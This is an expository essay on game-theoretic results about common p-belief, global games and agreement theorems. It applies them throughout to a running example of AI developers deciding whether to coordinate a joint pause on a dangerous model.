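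Morris and Shin conclude that parties can coordinate with much weaker beliefs if they reliably follow a plan than if they choose for themselves at each stage. The parties would also need weaker beliefs if they shared the losses from failed attempts, because a party that stayed out would then bear some of the loss when the other acted alone.

Their comparison also applies to the timing of a pause. The two generals could solve the problem of variable delays by accepting a short period in which only one of them attacks. But suppose that two developers each choose when to start pausing, and that each loses more from a day of pausing alone than it gains from a day of pausing together. The first developer's report always arrives, either immediately or a day later with equal probability, but it is undated.

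If the second developer plans to pause three days after receiving the report, then three days after sending it, the first thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the second has paused. So the first waits until the fourth day. But if the first plans to pause on the fourth day, the second waits until four days after receiving the report, because only then can it be sure that four days have passed since the report was sent. The first would then wait until the fifth day. No pair of pause times satisfies both developers, so neither ever pauses. Developers can easily avoid this by naming a calendar date, but a promise to pause "shortly after" a warning might fail for this reason.

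Common belief is also needed when the parties' information changes slightly. *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996) argues that two patterns of information count as similar only if the players have common belief that each player's information is similar. If a developer replaces its test with one that almost always gives the same result, an existing plan for a joint pause may still break down unless the developers' beliefs about each other also almost always stay the same.

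### When parties can choose how far to go

In the cases so far, each developer either pauses or continues. Morris and Shin show that common *p*-belief may not be enough for coordination when the parties can choose from a continuous range of actions. In their example, two people choose where on a long street to meet, depending on the weather, but it can be restated for developers who choose how long to pause.

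Suppose each developer can pause for any length of time from zero to twelve months. A long pause is better for both if the danger is severe, and a short one is better if it is mild. Each developer benefits when the other chooses the right length, but its own choice affects its payoff only through a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the two lengths. Severe and mild danger are equally likely. The first developer learns the severity exactly, while the second's test is wrong 5 percent of the time. The severity is common 0.95-belief whenever the test is right.

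To minimise the expected penalty, each developer chooses the average of the lengths the other might choose, weighted by their probabilities. If the danger is severe, the first developer gives 95 percent weight to the length the second would choose after a severe result and 5 percent to the length it would choose after a mild one. If the danger is mild, it reverses the weights. The difference between the first developer's two lengths is therefore 95 − 5 = 90 percent of the difference between the second's, and by the same reasoning the second's difference is 90 percent of the first's. So the first's difference must equal 81 percent of itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

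Both developers choose the same length whether the danger is severe or mild. A more accurate test would not change this if it still sometimes made mistakes. Morris and Shin report that later work by Shin and Timothy Williamson extends the point to any convention in which people choose from a continuum. Such a convention can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur.

Limiting the options avoids this difficulty. If the developers can pause only for one month or for twelve, a 5 percent doubt about the other's result is too small to make either of them switch. Developers with slightly different evidence may therefore find it easier to follow an agreement that lists a few fixed responses than one that requires a response proportional to the danger.

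### Iterated *p*-belief and gradual adjustment

Common *p*-belief is one of several ways to put probability into the definition of common knowledge. Morris compares these definitions, which are all equivalent when *p* is 1 but can differ greatly when *p* is lower.

Iterated *p*-belief is one alternative to common *p*-belief, and it follows the usual description of common knowledge between two parties. A fact is iterated *p*-belief if each party *p*-believes it, each *p*-believes that the other *p*-believes it, each *p*-believes that the other *p*-believes that the first party *p*-believes it, and so on. Common *p*-belief is different because each step after the first requires each party to *p*-believe that both parties hold the belief from the previous step, rather than only that the other party does.

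Morris shows the difference with six equally likely states. For two developers, suppose that a model is dangerous in states 1, 2 and 3. The first developer's evidence shows whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3}, {4} or {5, 6}. The second's shows only whether it is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. With *p* set to 0.6, their beliefs are as follows:

| Belief | States in which it holds |
|---|---|
| The first 0.6-believes that the model is dangerous | 1, 2, 3 |
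| The second 0.6-believes that the model is dangerous | 1, 3, 4 |
| The first 0.6-believes that the second 0.6-believes it | 3, 4 |
| The second 0.6-believes that the first 0.6-believes it | 1, 3, 4 |
| Both 0.6-believe it | 1, 3 |
| Both 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe it | 3 |
| Both 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe it | none |

In state 3, the developers have iterated 0.6-belief that the model is dangerous. The second developer cannot tell whether the state is 1, 3 or 4. It gives probability 2/3 to the first developer believing that the model is dangerous, which is true in states 1 and 3. It also gives probability 2/3 to the first believing that the second believes the model is dangerous, which is true in states 3 and 4. Longer chains of belief repeat this pattern. But both are true only in state 3, to which the second developer gives probability 1/3. Common 0.6-belief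 requires it to give at least 0.6 to both being true together, so common 0.6-belief fails in every state.

The gap can be much wider than this. Morris constructs a case in which a fact is almost always iterated 0.999-belief but never even common 0.501-belief. The case is extremely artificial, since its number of states has more than 13,000 digits, but his proof rules out such a gap only when there are fewer than nine states. He also gives a game in which two players gain 9 each if they act together, and a player who acts alone loses 10. With information like this, they never act, even though it is almost always iterated 0.999-belief that acting together would benefit them both. So even when each party is confident in every separate statement about the other, they may not act together.

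Iterated *p*-belief is more useful for predicting how parties adjust to each other over time. Morris imagines players who keep to their plans for many rounds, learn how the plans perform, and then each switch to the best reply to what the other has been doing. In a given state, both players keep acting through every revision if and only if the events on which they first acted are iterated *p*-belief in that state, where *p* is again the action threshold. He concedes that this process is "not especially compelling", but draws the general lesson that gradual adjustment depends on beliefs about beliefs.

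In the running example, whether developers keep pausing can depend on the rule they start with. Suppose that pausing costs 0.7 and that each developer starts by pausing only when both of its own tests are positive. A developer that is sure of the danger then sees the other pause 64 percent of the time, which is too rarely to justify the cost. Each therefore stops pausing, and neither has any reason to start again. If they had started by pausing on any positive result, each would have seen the other pause 96 percent of the time and kept pausing. An initial agreement to pause only on two positive results could therefore fail among developers who would have kept an agreement to pause on any positive result.

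### Repeated common *p*-belief and false alarms

Around the same time, Tilman Börgers, and separately Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, proposed a stricter definition, which Fagin and Halpern called probabilistic common knowledge and Morris calls repeated common *p*-belief. Everyone must *p*-believe the fact, then *p*-believe both that the fact is true and that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on, with the fact included at every level. The corresponding test is whether an event *F* has occurred such that, whenever *F* occurs, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to *F* and the fact both being true.

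This matters for tests that can raise false alarms. Suppose, out of every ten positive results a developer gets, six come from a dangerous model that also tested positive for the other developer, two come from a dangerous model that the other developer's tests missed, and two come from a safe model that tested positive for both developers. A developer with a positive result is then 80 percent sure that the model is dangerous and equally sure that the other developer has a positive result. When both have positive results, the danger is common 0.8-belief.

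At a cost of 0.7, pausing on a positive result is not worthwhile, because a pause succeeds only if the model is dangerous and the other developer also pauses, and the probability of both is only 60 percent. In such cases the developers need repeated common *p*-belief, with *p* equal to the cost. Ordinary common *p*-belief is enough in the running example only because a positive result there removes all doubt about the danger.

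The two definitions nearly coincide when *p* is close to 1, so Morris concentrates on common *p*-belief. Repeated common *p*-belief implies common *p*-belief, and common *p*-belief implies repeated common belief at level 2*p* − 1, because the chances of being wrong about the two things can at most add up. Common 0.96-belief therefore guarantees a repeated level of at least 0.92, but common 0.6-belief guarantees only 0.2. Evidence about AI systems seldom supports probabilities close to 1, so developers deciding on a pause would need to consider the combined probability directly.

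### Weak common *p*-belief and the harm from private information

More evidence does not always help developers to coordinate. Morris gives an example in which extra private information destroys common *p*-belief completely. The possible states are 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Suppose the model is safe only in state 0, which has a probability of 1 percent, and each later state is 99 percent as likely as the one before it.

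With no further information, both developers are 99 percent sure that the model is dangerous, and each knows that the other has the same evidence. The danger is common 0.99-belief. If pausing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.6, both can pause, each with an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.6 = 0.39.

Now suppose that each developer gets a private reading. The first learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the state, and the second learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on contains it. In state 0, the first developer knows that the model is safe, so it continues. If the second learns that the state is 0 or 1, it gives state 1 a probability of 0.99/1.99, or just under 50 percent. That is less than the loss from pausing, so the second continues too. If the first learns that the state is 1 or 2, it knows that the model is dangerous, but it considers state 1, where the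 second continues, slightly more likely than state 2, so it also continues.

The same argument applies to every later pair, as in the electronic mail game. Even in state 1,000, where each developer is certain of the danger and certain that the other is too, neither pauses. For any *p* of 1/2 or more, the danger is no longer common *p*-belief in any state, and the developers' expected payoff has fallen from 0.39 to zero. If both had seen the exact state, they could have paused whenever the model was dangerous and earned about 0.396 each, slightly more than with no information.

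The damage comes from how the two readings overlap, which always leaves each developer thinking it slightly more likely that the other has the less alarming of two possible readings. In the running example, by contrast, more private tests make a joint pause easier, because a developer with a positive result can be confident that the other has one. Private testing therefore helps if developers who find a danger can expect others to have found it too.

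Small observation errors can produce overlapping readings like these. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two people each observe a number between 0 and 1, on a scale that wraps around at the ends, and their readings may differ slightly. Someone whose reading is close to the edge of an event, such as "the score is above 0.7", is not confident that the other's reading falls inside it. Someone slightly further in cannot be confident about the beliefs of a person closer to the edge, and so on. For any *p* above 1/2, such an event is never common *p*-belief once the error is small enough, although with no error it is common *p*-belief whenever it occurs.

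Morris uses the staggered example to motivate another definition, which he credits to John Geanakoplos. A fact is weak common *p*-belief if it is common *p*-belief given the parties' actual information, or would be if they ignored some of it. Extra information can never reduce weak common *p*-belief, because the parties could always ignore it. After the private readings, the danger is still weak common 0.99-belief in every state. This doesn't help developers decide whether to pause, because a developer that has learned that the model is safe won't ignore that and pause anyway.

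Weak common *p*-belief is the right notion for studying agreement. If two people with the same prior have weak common *p*-belief that their estimates of some quantity differ, with *p* close to 1, the difference must be small. The proof compares the averages of their estimates over an event, and finer information within the event does not change those averages. But agreeing on estimates is not enough for joint action. In state 1,000 of the staggered example, both developers give the danger a probability of 1, so their estimates agree exactly, yet both continue.

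## 1993 to 2020: how costs, private evidence and group size set the bar

Two developers that are both certain of a danger may still fail to pause if their private evidence leaves each less than half sure that the other is certain too. They might succeed if they could act on a weaker belief. The strength of belief they need depends on what a developer would lose by pausing alone and gain if others joined in.

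### The cost of acting alone

Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, give a general formula for the confidence that a joint action requires. When each party has only two options, it reduces to

action threshold = loss / (loss + gain)

The loss is how much worse off a party is for acting when the others do not. The gain is how much better off it is for acting when all the others do too. In the running example, the loss is *c* and the gain is 1 − *c*, so the threshold is again *c*.

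The threshold can change even when the danger and the tests stay the same. Suppose that *c* is 0.6 and that a developer pausing alone also loses 0.4 worth of customers to its rival. The loss rises to 1 while the gain stays at 0.4, so the threshold rises from 60 percent to about 71 percent. If instead no customers leave and a fund repays half the cost of any failed pause, the loss falls to 0.3 and the threshold to about 43 percent.

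### When a high probability is enough

A threshold below one half makes joint action much easier. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria survive when the payoffs are almost always, but not quite always, what the players take them to be. Their answer rests on a link between how likely an event is and how often it is common belief. Morris states the link for two parties with the same prior. For any *r* below 1/2,

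P(*F* is common *r*-belief) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(*F*)) × (1 − *r*)/(1 − 2*r*)

Here *F* must combine one condition on what the first party observes with one on what the second observes. "Both developers have a positive result" qualifies, because each developer can check its own half. If *F* has a probability of 0.95 and *r* is 0.4, the fraction on the right is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so *F* is common 0.4-belief with a probability of at least 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85. The bound holds however the two parties got their information.

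The proof first removes the 5 percent of cases in which *F* fails. If some observation would lead a developer to give the remaining cases a probability below 40 percent, the proof also removes every case in which the developer makes that observation. This step repeats until no such observation is left. The cases that remain form a 0.4-evident event, and *F* is common 0.4-belief in all of them.

Whenever an observation drops out, more than 60 percent of the cases in which the developer would make it were already lost. Fewer than 40 percent are new losses, so the new losses are less than two-thirds of the old ones. Each lost case can count as an old loss only once, because one developer's observation has already dropped out there and only the other's still can. New losses therefore make up at most two-thirds of the total. The original 5 percent make up at least a third, so the total cannot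 exceed 15 percent.

At *r* = 1/2, each loss can cause another just as large, so the losses can keep spreading. Kajii and Morris show that an event can then have any probability short of 1 and still never be common *r*-belief. They also show that the bound for lower values of *r* cannot be improved. For events that the parties cannot verify by each checking half, such as "the model is dangerous", they prove only a weaker guarantee, 50 percent instead of 85 percent with the same numbers.

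The bound doesn't help with a danger that was unlikely beforehand, because it depends on the prior probability of *F*. In the running example, *F* is the event that the model is dangerous and both developers have a positive result, and its prior probability is 1/2 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.46. When *r* is 0.4, the bound is positive only if that probability is above 2/3, so here it is negative, even though the danger is common 0.96-belief whenever *F* occurs. For rare dangers, common belief has to come from well-designed tests or from an announcement.

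The bound becomes useful once a public report has convinced everyone that a danger is likely. Suppose that after an auditor's briefing, both developers think it 95 percent likely that neither holds private evidence against the finding. If a joint pause benefits both whenever neither holds such evidence, and the cost is 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which both pause at least 85 percent of the time, even allowing for stray private evidence.

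A shared prior is essential here, although Monderer and Samet's theorem did not need one. Kajii and Morris construct a case in which two people are both almost certain of an event but have different priors over the detailed states. A version with two developers has a row of 200 states, with the model safe only in the first two. Each developer's evidence usually narrows the state down to two neighbours, and its prior then makes it 99 percent sure that the true state is the one nearer the safe end. Both developers start out 99 percent sure that the model is dangerous, but the danger is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.01. Developers with different views of how AI systems fail could be in a similar position.

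The requirement becomes much stricter in larger groups. If the parties' thresholds add up to less than 1, Kajii and Morris's bound becomes

P(*F* is common *p*-belief) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(*F*)) × (1 − smallest threshold)/(1 − sum of the thresholds)

With three developers whose thresholds are each 0.3 and P(*F*) at 0.95, the guarantee is 65 percent. If ten developers had equal thresholds, each threshold would need to be below 0.1. The thresholds need not be equal. Two developers with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2 get a guarantee of 60 percent, so a subsidy that makes pausing cheap for one developer can offset a high cost to the other.

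All these guarantees hold even under the worst possible pattern of information. Kajii and Morris note that every strict equilibrium survives a small enough doubt about the payoffs if the number of states has a fixed limit or the parties' signals are independent. Outsiders predicting what developers will do may not know the pattern. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2025) study an analyst who can only approximate each player's beliefs and does not know how those beliefs are correlated, and they give a condition under which a prediction still holds.

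### Private estimates of severity

One such pattern arises when developers estimate how severe a danger is. Suppose a joint pause returns the severity *s* instead of 1. A developer's net payoff is then *s* − *c* if both pause, −*c* if it pauses alone and 0 if it continues. If the severity were common knowledge, both could pause at any severity above *c*.

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, examined what happens when each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They called this a global game. Suppose that the cost is 0.6 and that each developer has an estimate very close to the true severity. A developer whose estimate is below 0.6 continues, because even a joint pause would not be worth the cost.

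If a developer's estimate is just above 0.6, the other's is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is a nearly one-half chance that the other's estimate is below 0.6 and the other continues. Pausing then returns only about 0.3 on average, so the first developer continues too. That raises the level below which both continue, and the same argument applies to estimates just above the new level. The level stops rising only when half the severity covers the cost, at *s* = 2*c*, or 1.2.

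At severities between 0.6 and 1.2, the developers do not pause, even though both know the severity almost exactly and would gain from pausing together. More precise estimates would not help, because a developer at the margin can't tell whether the other's estimate is above or below its own, however small the errors are.

This problem does not arise in the running example, where no developer has a barely positive result. With a graded estimate, some developers are always near the cutoff, and doubt spreads from them to the others. A test that clearly separates dangerous models from safe ones may therefore support a joint pause better than a precise score.

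The argument so far rules out pausing below 2*c*, but it does not show that developers pause above it. If pausing alone is never worthwhile, both continuing remains an equilibrium at every severity. A unique outcome requires some severities at which a developer would pause even if the other continued. Suppose a developer would do so above 5, where its own pause would prevent enough harm. A developer with an estimate just below 5 thinks the other will pause with probability of about one half, so its expected benefit from pausing is about 2.5, far more than the cost of 0.6. It therefore pauses, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates, down to 1.2.

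This works even if the actual danger is far below 5, as long as both developers considered a severity that high possible beforehand. But there may be no severity at which a developer would pause alone. If both developers use the same dangerous model and either could cause all of the harm, one developer pausing alone prevents none of it, and the theory does not rule out that both continue.

Morris and Shin (2000) give an example with two investors in *Global Games*. An investor gets *θ* if the other also invests, *θ* − 1 if she invests alone and 0 if she does not invest. She invests whatever the other does when *θ* is above 1, and never invests when it is below 0. If each investor estimates *θ* with a private error, of any size, the only outcome is that each invests when her estimate is above 1/2, although both would gain from investing together at any *θ* above 0. For games with two players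 and two actions each, van Damme and Carlsson proved that vanishing errors always lead to the "risk-dominant" outcome. In a symmetric game, this means each player takes the action that is best if the other is equally likely to take either one.

People can behave this way without going through the whole chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin's shortcut for large groups is to estimate the state, treat every possible share of participants as equally likely, and choose the best action on that assumption. It works because a party can't infer from its own estimate how that estimate ranks among the others'. Harrison's *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites experiments from 2009 and 2014 as strong support for the theory's predictions.

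The theory is less definite about developers that differ from each other. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in 2000 that the outcome is still unique as the errors vanish, for any number of players and actions, if a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. But that outcome may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which nobody knows for evaluations of AI models.

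### Public estimates

A public estimate removes each developer's doubt about what the other has seen. If an auditor publishes its estimate and the developers have no other evidence, both can pause at any estimated severity above *c* instead of 2*c*. With a severity of 1 and a cost of 0.6, publication allows a joint pause that private estimates would rule out, though it does not guarantee one.

Most developers would have both kinds of evidence. In Morris and Shin's investment example, let *σ* be the standard deviation of the errors in the private estimates and *τ* that of the error in the public one. The outcome is unique when

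(*σ*²/*τ*⁴) × (*σ*² + *τ*²)/(*σ*² + 2*τ*²) ≤ 2π

If *τ* is 0.1, for example, there is a unique outcome when *σ* is 0.02 but not necessarily when it is 0.05. The private estimates must be much more precise than the public one for the doubts they create to produce a unique outcome. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, report the criticism that markets themselves generate prices and other public signals, which can make several outcomes possible again.

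Even when the outcome is unique, public evidence has more influence than its accuracy alone would justify, because each party also uses it to predict what the others will do. Morris and Shin measure this by how far a private estimate would have to rise to offset a given fall in the public one. In their example, when both estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and the public estimate is 1/2, the public estimate has about twice the influence its accuracy would justify. They suggest that this is why financial markets can seem to overreact to central bank announcements.

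As evidence, they cite the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on television advertising during the Super Bowl. He found that companies that pay extra for very large audiences tend to sell products that people want partly because others have them, such as computers and beer, rather than products such as batteries. The test is indirect because Chwe had to judge himself which products belonged in which group.

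The same influence can lead everyone into the same mistake. Suppose a public report is too reassuring and two developers each have much better private evidence. Each will largely disregard the report when estimating the danger. But each will also expect the other's estimate to be somewhat lower than its own, because the report is still weak evidence that the danger is mild. Morris and Shin show that such pessimism can block a joint action even when the public signal has almost no effect on anyone's own estimate.

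The running example shows another way this can happen. Suppose that an auditor runs two tests on the model and publishes the results, and that the developers run none. If the model is dangerous, both developers pause 96 percent of the time, up from 92 percent when each ran two private tests, and neither ever pauses alone. But in the other 4 percent, both continue and nobody knows of the danger. With private tests, both developers miss the danger less than 0.2 percent of the time. In most failures of private testing, one developer pauses alone and has a positive result it could show the other. Publishing four tests instead of two would keep the benefits of both arrangements. If the tests could raise false alarms, a public false alarm would also lead both developers to pause over a safe model.

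Developers might announce their own estimates instead of relying on an auditor. Morris and Shin find that the incentive to be truthful depends on whether a party that stays out benefits when the other acts. If it does not benefit, both parties can report honestly and act together whenever that is worthwhile. If it does, each would like to persuade the other to act even when it does not intend to act itself, so neither can fully trust the other's report. A developer that expects to win customers while a rival pauses therefore has a reason to exaggerate a danger.

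### Larger groups

The number of developers matters too. Suppose that *n* developers each run two tests and that a pause succeeds only if all of them take part. If one developer has a positive result and the tests err independently, each of the others has one with probability 0.96, so

P(all the others have a positive result | own positive result) = 0.96^(*n* − 1)

For two developers this is 0.96, as before, and for ten it is about 0.69. At a cost of 0.6, up to 13 developers can pause together but 14 cannot, even though each developer's evidence is as good as before. With three tests each, the figure for ten developers rises to 0.93, and up to 64 could pause together at the same cost.

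Common knowledge in the everyday sense also disappears as a group grows. People often claim common knowledge of things they are not strictly certain of. One way to make this precise uses the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that believing something means giving it a stably high probability. A group then has ordinary common knowledge if its members have common belief at a level high enough to count as plain belief. In the running example, a developer in a group of 18 gives a probability of less than one half to all the others having found the danger, so it cannot plainly believe that they have. But what the group can do does not change suddenly at this point, and at a cost of 0.4 all 18 could still pause together.

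With private estimates of severity, the bar rises faster. Kajii and Morris's 2020 survey reports that in symmetric games with two actions, the outcome that survives small doubts is the one where each player takes the action that would be best if every possible number of other participants were equally likely. With *n* developers, anywhere from zero to *n* − 1 others can pause, so under this assumption all of them pause with probability 1/*n*. The severity then has to reach *nc*, so ten developers would pause together only if the danger were at least ten times the cost to each.

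### When part of the group is enough

These figures improve sharply if a pause can succeed without every developer taking part. The table gives them first for ten developers with two tests each, then for ten with private estimates of severity. Payoffs are as before, except that the pause succeeds when the required number of developers take part.

| Developers needed, out of ten | Probability that enough others have a positive result, given one's own | Lowest severity for a joint pause with private estimates |
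|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 10*c* |
| 9 | 0.95 | 5*c* |
| 8 | 0.996 | 3.3*c* |
| 6 | above 0.9999 | 2*c* |

If a pause can succeed without one of the ten developers, most of the doubt about the tests disappears and the severity required under private estimates halves. If six of the ten are enough, the required severity is no higher than for two developers. However, the table assumes that only the developers that pause benefit from a successful pause. If the others also benefited, each developer might prefer to leave the pausing to others.

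*Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2020) adapts common *p*-belief to this situation. Its version, factional belief, requires a given share of the group, instead of everyone, to *p*-believe the fact, to *p*-believe that such a share *p*-believes it, and so on. As with ordinary common *p*-belief, a single event can replace this endless list of conditions. Whenever that event occurs, at least the given share of the group must *p*-believe both the event and the fact.

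They use this to study groups whose members each observe only a few others. In their example, a large population is arranged in a grid, and each person can see the attitudes of four neighbours. Some people would never revolt. The rest would revolt if they were at least 40 percent sure that half the population would join in. The public mood is equally likely to be hostile or favourable to the government. If it is hostile, 80 percent of people are willing to revolt on these terms, compared with 20 percent if it is favourable.

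A willing person with two willing neighbours has seen three willing people out of five, counting herself, so she puts the probability of a hostile mood at 80 percent. With only one willing neighbour, she would put it at 20 percent. About 78 percent of the population are willing and have at least two willing neighbours if the mood is hostile, compared with fewer than 4 percent if it is favourable. So if everyone in this position plans to revolt, each of them can be confident enough that more than half the population will revolt, although she has seen only four other people.

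Such revolts would be impossible under the stricter standard Chwe had studied earlier, in which people revolt only if they are certain that enough others will. Each member of a group that revolts must then be in direct contact with every other member, and large groups of this kind are rare in many networks. If developers share safety findings only through separate agreements between pairs, and each insists on certainty, only those that all have agreements with one another can act together. If a high probability is enough, a developer can also use what it learns from its partners to infer what the rest have probably found.

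This kind of inference works best in large populations, where the share of willing people is predictable once the mood is known. In a group of ten developers, one or two unexpected refusals could decide whether a pause succeeds. Burrell and Schoenebeck also determine only the largest revolt an equilibrium can support, and do not predict whether it will happen.

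## 1976 to 2026: does exchanging test results create common belief?

So far, each developer in the running example has had to infer what the other found. They could instead exchange either their conclusions, such as a probability that the model is dangerous, or the test results behind them. Which they share affects how accurate their final estimate is and whether they can act on it together.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

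Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

Suppose it is common knowledge that the first developer puts the probability of danger at *q*₁ and the second puts it at *q*₂. Then a public event has occurred, and the developers hold these estimates in every state where it occurs. The first developer's evidence divides those states into groups, and the probability of danger is *q*₁ in each group. The probability given the whole event is a weighted average of the group probabilities, so it is also *q*₁. The second developer's evidence divides the event differently, but the same reasoning gives a probability of *q*₂. If the developers share a prior, the probability of danger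 given the event is the same for both, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

It is not enough for each developer to know the other's estimate. In an example from Aumann, adapted here to two developers, four states are equally likely and the model is dangerous in states 1 and 4. The first developer can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The second can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}.

If the true state is 1, the first developer's estimate is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. The estimates differ even though each developer can work out the other's. These estimates are not common knowledge, because the second developer cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 the first could not rule out state 4, where the second would be certain of the danger.

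According to Aumann, if two people trust each other, their estimates become common knowledge when they tell each other what they are. The theorem also requires a shared prior. Aumann cites the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions still often disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning. Later research examined this possibility.

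### When estimates are only common *p*-belief

Monderer and Samet showed that the theorem still holds approximately when common *p*-belief replaces common knowledge. If the estimates of two people with the same prior are common *p*-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) halved this limit to 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.95, the limit falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

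In Neeman's proof, each developer has an event that it can recognise. Whenever this event occurs, the developer holds its stated estimate and believes with probability at least *p* that the other's event has occurred too. Let *m* be the probability of danger when both events occur. The first developer's estimate is an average over its own event. At least a share *p* of that event overlaps with the other's, where the probability of danger is *m*. In the rest, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The estimate therefore lies between *pm* and *pm* + (1 − *p*). The same limits apply to the second developer, so the two estimates differ by at most 1 − *p*.

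A three-state example shows that no smaller bound would be correct. Let *p* be 0.95. States 1 and 3 each have probability 1/21, state 2 has probability 19/21, and the model is dangerous in states 1 and 2. The first developer can tell only whether the state is 3, and the second only whether it is 1. In state 2, the first developer is certain that the model is dangerous, and the second is 95 percent sure. Both assign state 2 a probability of 0.95, so it is common 0.95-belief that they hold these estimates, which differ by exactly 0.05.

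The bound can also help diagnose a dispute. If two developers share a prior, and one says a danger is 90 percent likely while the other says 20 percent, their estimates cannot be common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.3. Either they began with different priors or at least one of them has serious doubts about what the other really thinks.

### Exchanging conclusions in turn

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how two people could reach agreement by exchanging only probabilities. One announces a probability, the other revises hers and announces it, and they continue taking turns. If they have the same prior and finitely many possible observations, they eventually agree.

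In Aumann's four-state example, the conversation takes four announcements:

1. The first developer announces 1/2. This reveals nothing, because it would have announced 1/2 in any state.
2. The second announces 1/3. In state 4 it would have announced 1, so the first can now rule out state 4.
3. The first announces 1/2 again. In state 3 it would now know that the model is safe and would have announced 0, so the second can rule out state 3.
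4. The second is left with states 1 and 2, and announces 1/2.

The first developer never changes its estimate, but when it repeats that estimate after hearing 1/3, the second developer learns something new. Each informative announcement lets the listener distinguish more states. With finitely many states, the announcements eventually stop revealing anything new. The estimates are then common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies.

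The conversation can look deadlocked for a long time. For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for *n* − 1 steps and agree at the next. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proves the stronger result that any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody contradicts a speaker who claims to be certain.

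In one of their examples, the two people announce 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4. Each repetition of 1/4 shows that the speaker lacks some piece of evidence that would have settled the question. A regulator who saw only the first four announcements would think the two had finished. Longer conversations can still be practical. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that honest, rational people with a common prior can agree after a conversation of reasonable length, using computations they can carry out efficiently.

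### What agreed conclusions can leave out

In the running example, the developers can learn everything that matters about the danger from each other's conclusions. A developer with a positive result announces a probability of 1, and the other immediately accepts it. If both announce 1/26, each can infer that all four tests were negative, and both lower their estimates to 1/626, or about 0.16 percent.

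People can also agree while holding evidence that, if shared, would change both their minds. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether their numbers match. Whatever she rolled, each person puts the probability of a match at 1/6. They agree from the start, and their agreement is common knowledge, but if either said what she had rolled, the other would know the answer. Something similar could happen if a danger depended on how two parts of a system interact and each developer had examined only one part.

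Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that exchanging estimates almost always leads in one step to the answer that pooling the evidence would give. The review illustrates this with slightly unfair dice. If the six numbers have different probabilities, ranging from 16.4 to 17.0 percent, anyone who announces the probability of a match reveals what she rolled. This works only if the announcement is precise, because most of those probabilities round to 17 percent. A developer that describes a risk as "high" reveals even less.

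Another of the review's examples concerns evidence that may overlap. In a version for developers, two evaluations exist. Each raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, and their errors are independent. Each developer has run one of them, chosen at random, and does not know which one the other ran. Both got an alarm, so each puts the probability of danger at 90 percent. After they exchange these estimates, it becomes

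(1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.81) / (1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.81 + 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94

The 0.9 and 0.1 apply if both ran the same evaluation, and the 0.81 and 0.01 apply if they ran different ones. If they had also named their evaluations, the answer would have been 90 percent for the same evaluation and almost 99 percent for different ones.

If two developers exchange conclusions in person and the cost of pausing is 0.95, they will not pause even when two separate evaluations have found the danger. If the cost is 0.92, they may both pause when they have only run the same evaluation twice, although that evidence does not justify pausing.

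People who share only their conclusions may also not learn how much evidence each of them has. Aumann imagines two people who start with no idea how biased a coin is. One sees three heads and a tail, and the other sees one head and three tails. They announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 that the next toss will be heads. Someone who had seen only a single head would also announce 2/3, so neither knows how much evidence is behind the other's estimate, and each may favour his own. They would eventually agree if they kept exchanging estimates, but they could agree on 1/2 at once if they described their tosses.

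### Common learning through private tests

Developers may be unwilling to exchange anything, for commercial or legal reasons. They might still reach common belief if each kept testing in private. In the running example, if both run *T* tests on a dangerous model, a developer with a positive result assigns probability 1 − (1/5)^*T* to the other having one too. They can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by running more tests.

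They can also learn that a model is safe. A developer with two negative results assigns probability 25/26 to the model being safe, and a slightly higher probability to the other developer also having two negative results. Safety is therefore common 0.96-belief when all four tests are negative.

Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2008 that this happens much more generally, a result they called common learning. As Awaya and Krishna describe it, the unknown fact stays fixed while each person privately observes a series of signals about it. If the signals have finitely many possible values and are independent across periods, the probability that the truth is common *p*-belief approaches 1 as the signals accumulate, for any *p* below 1. Different people's signals in the same period may be correlated.

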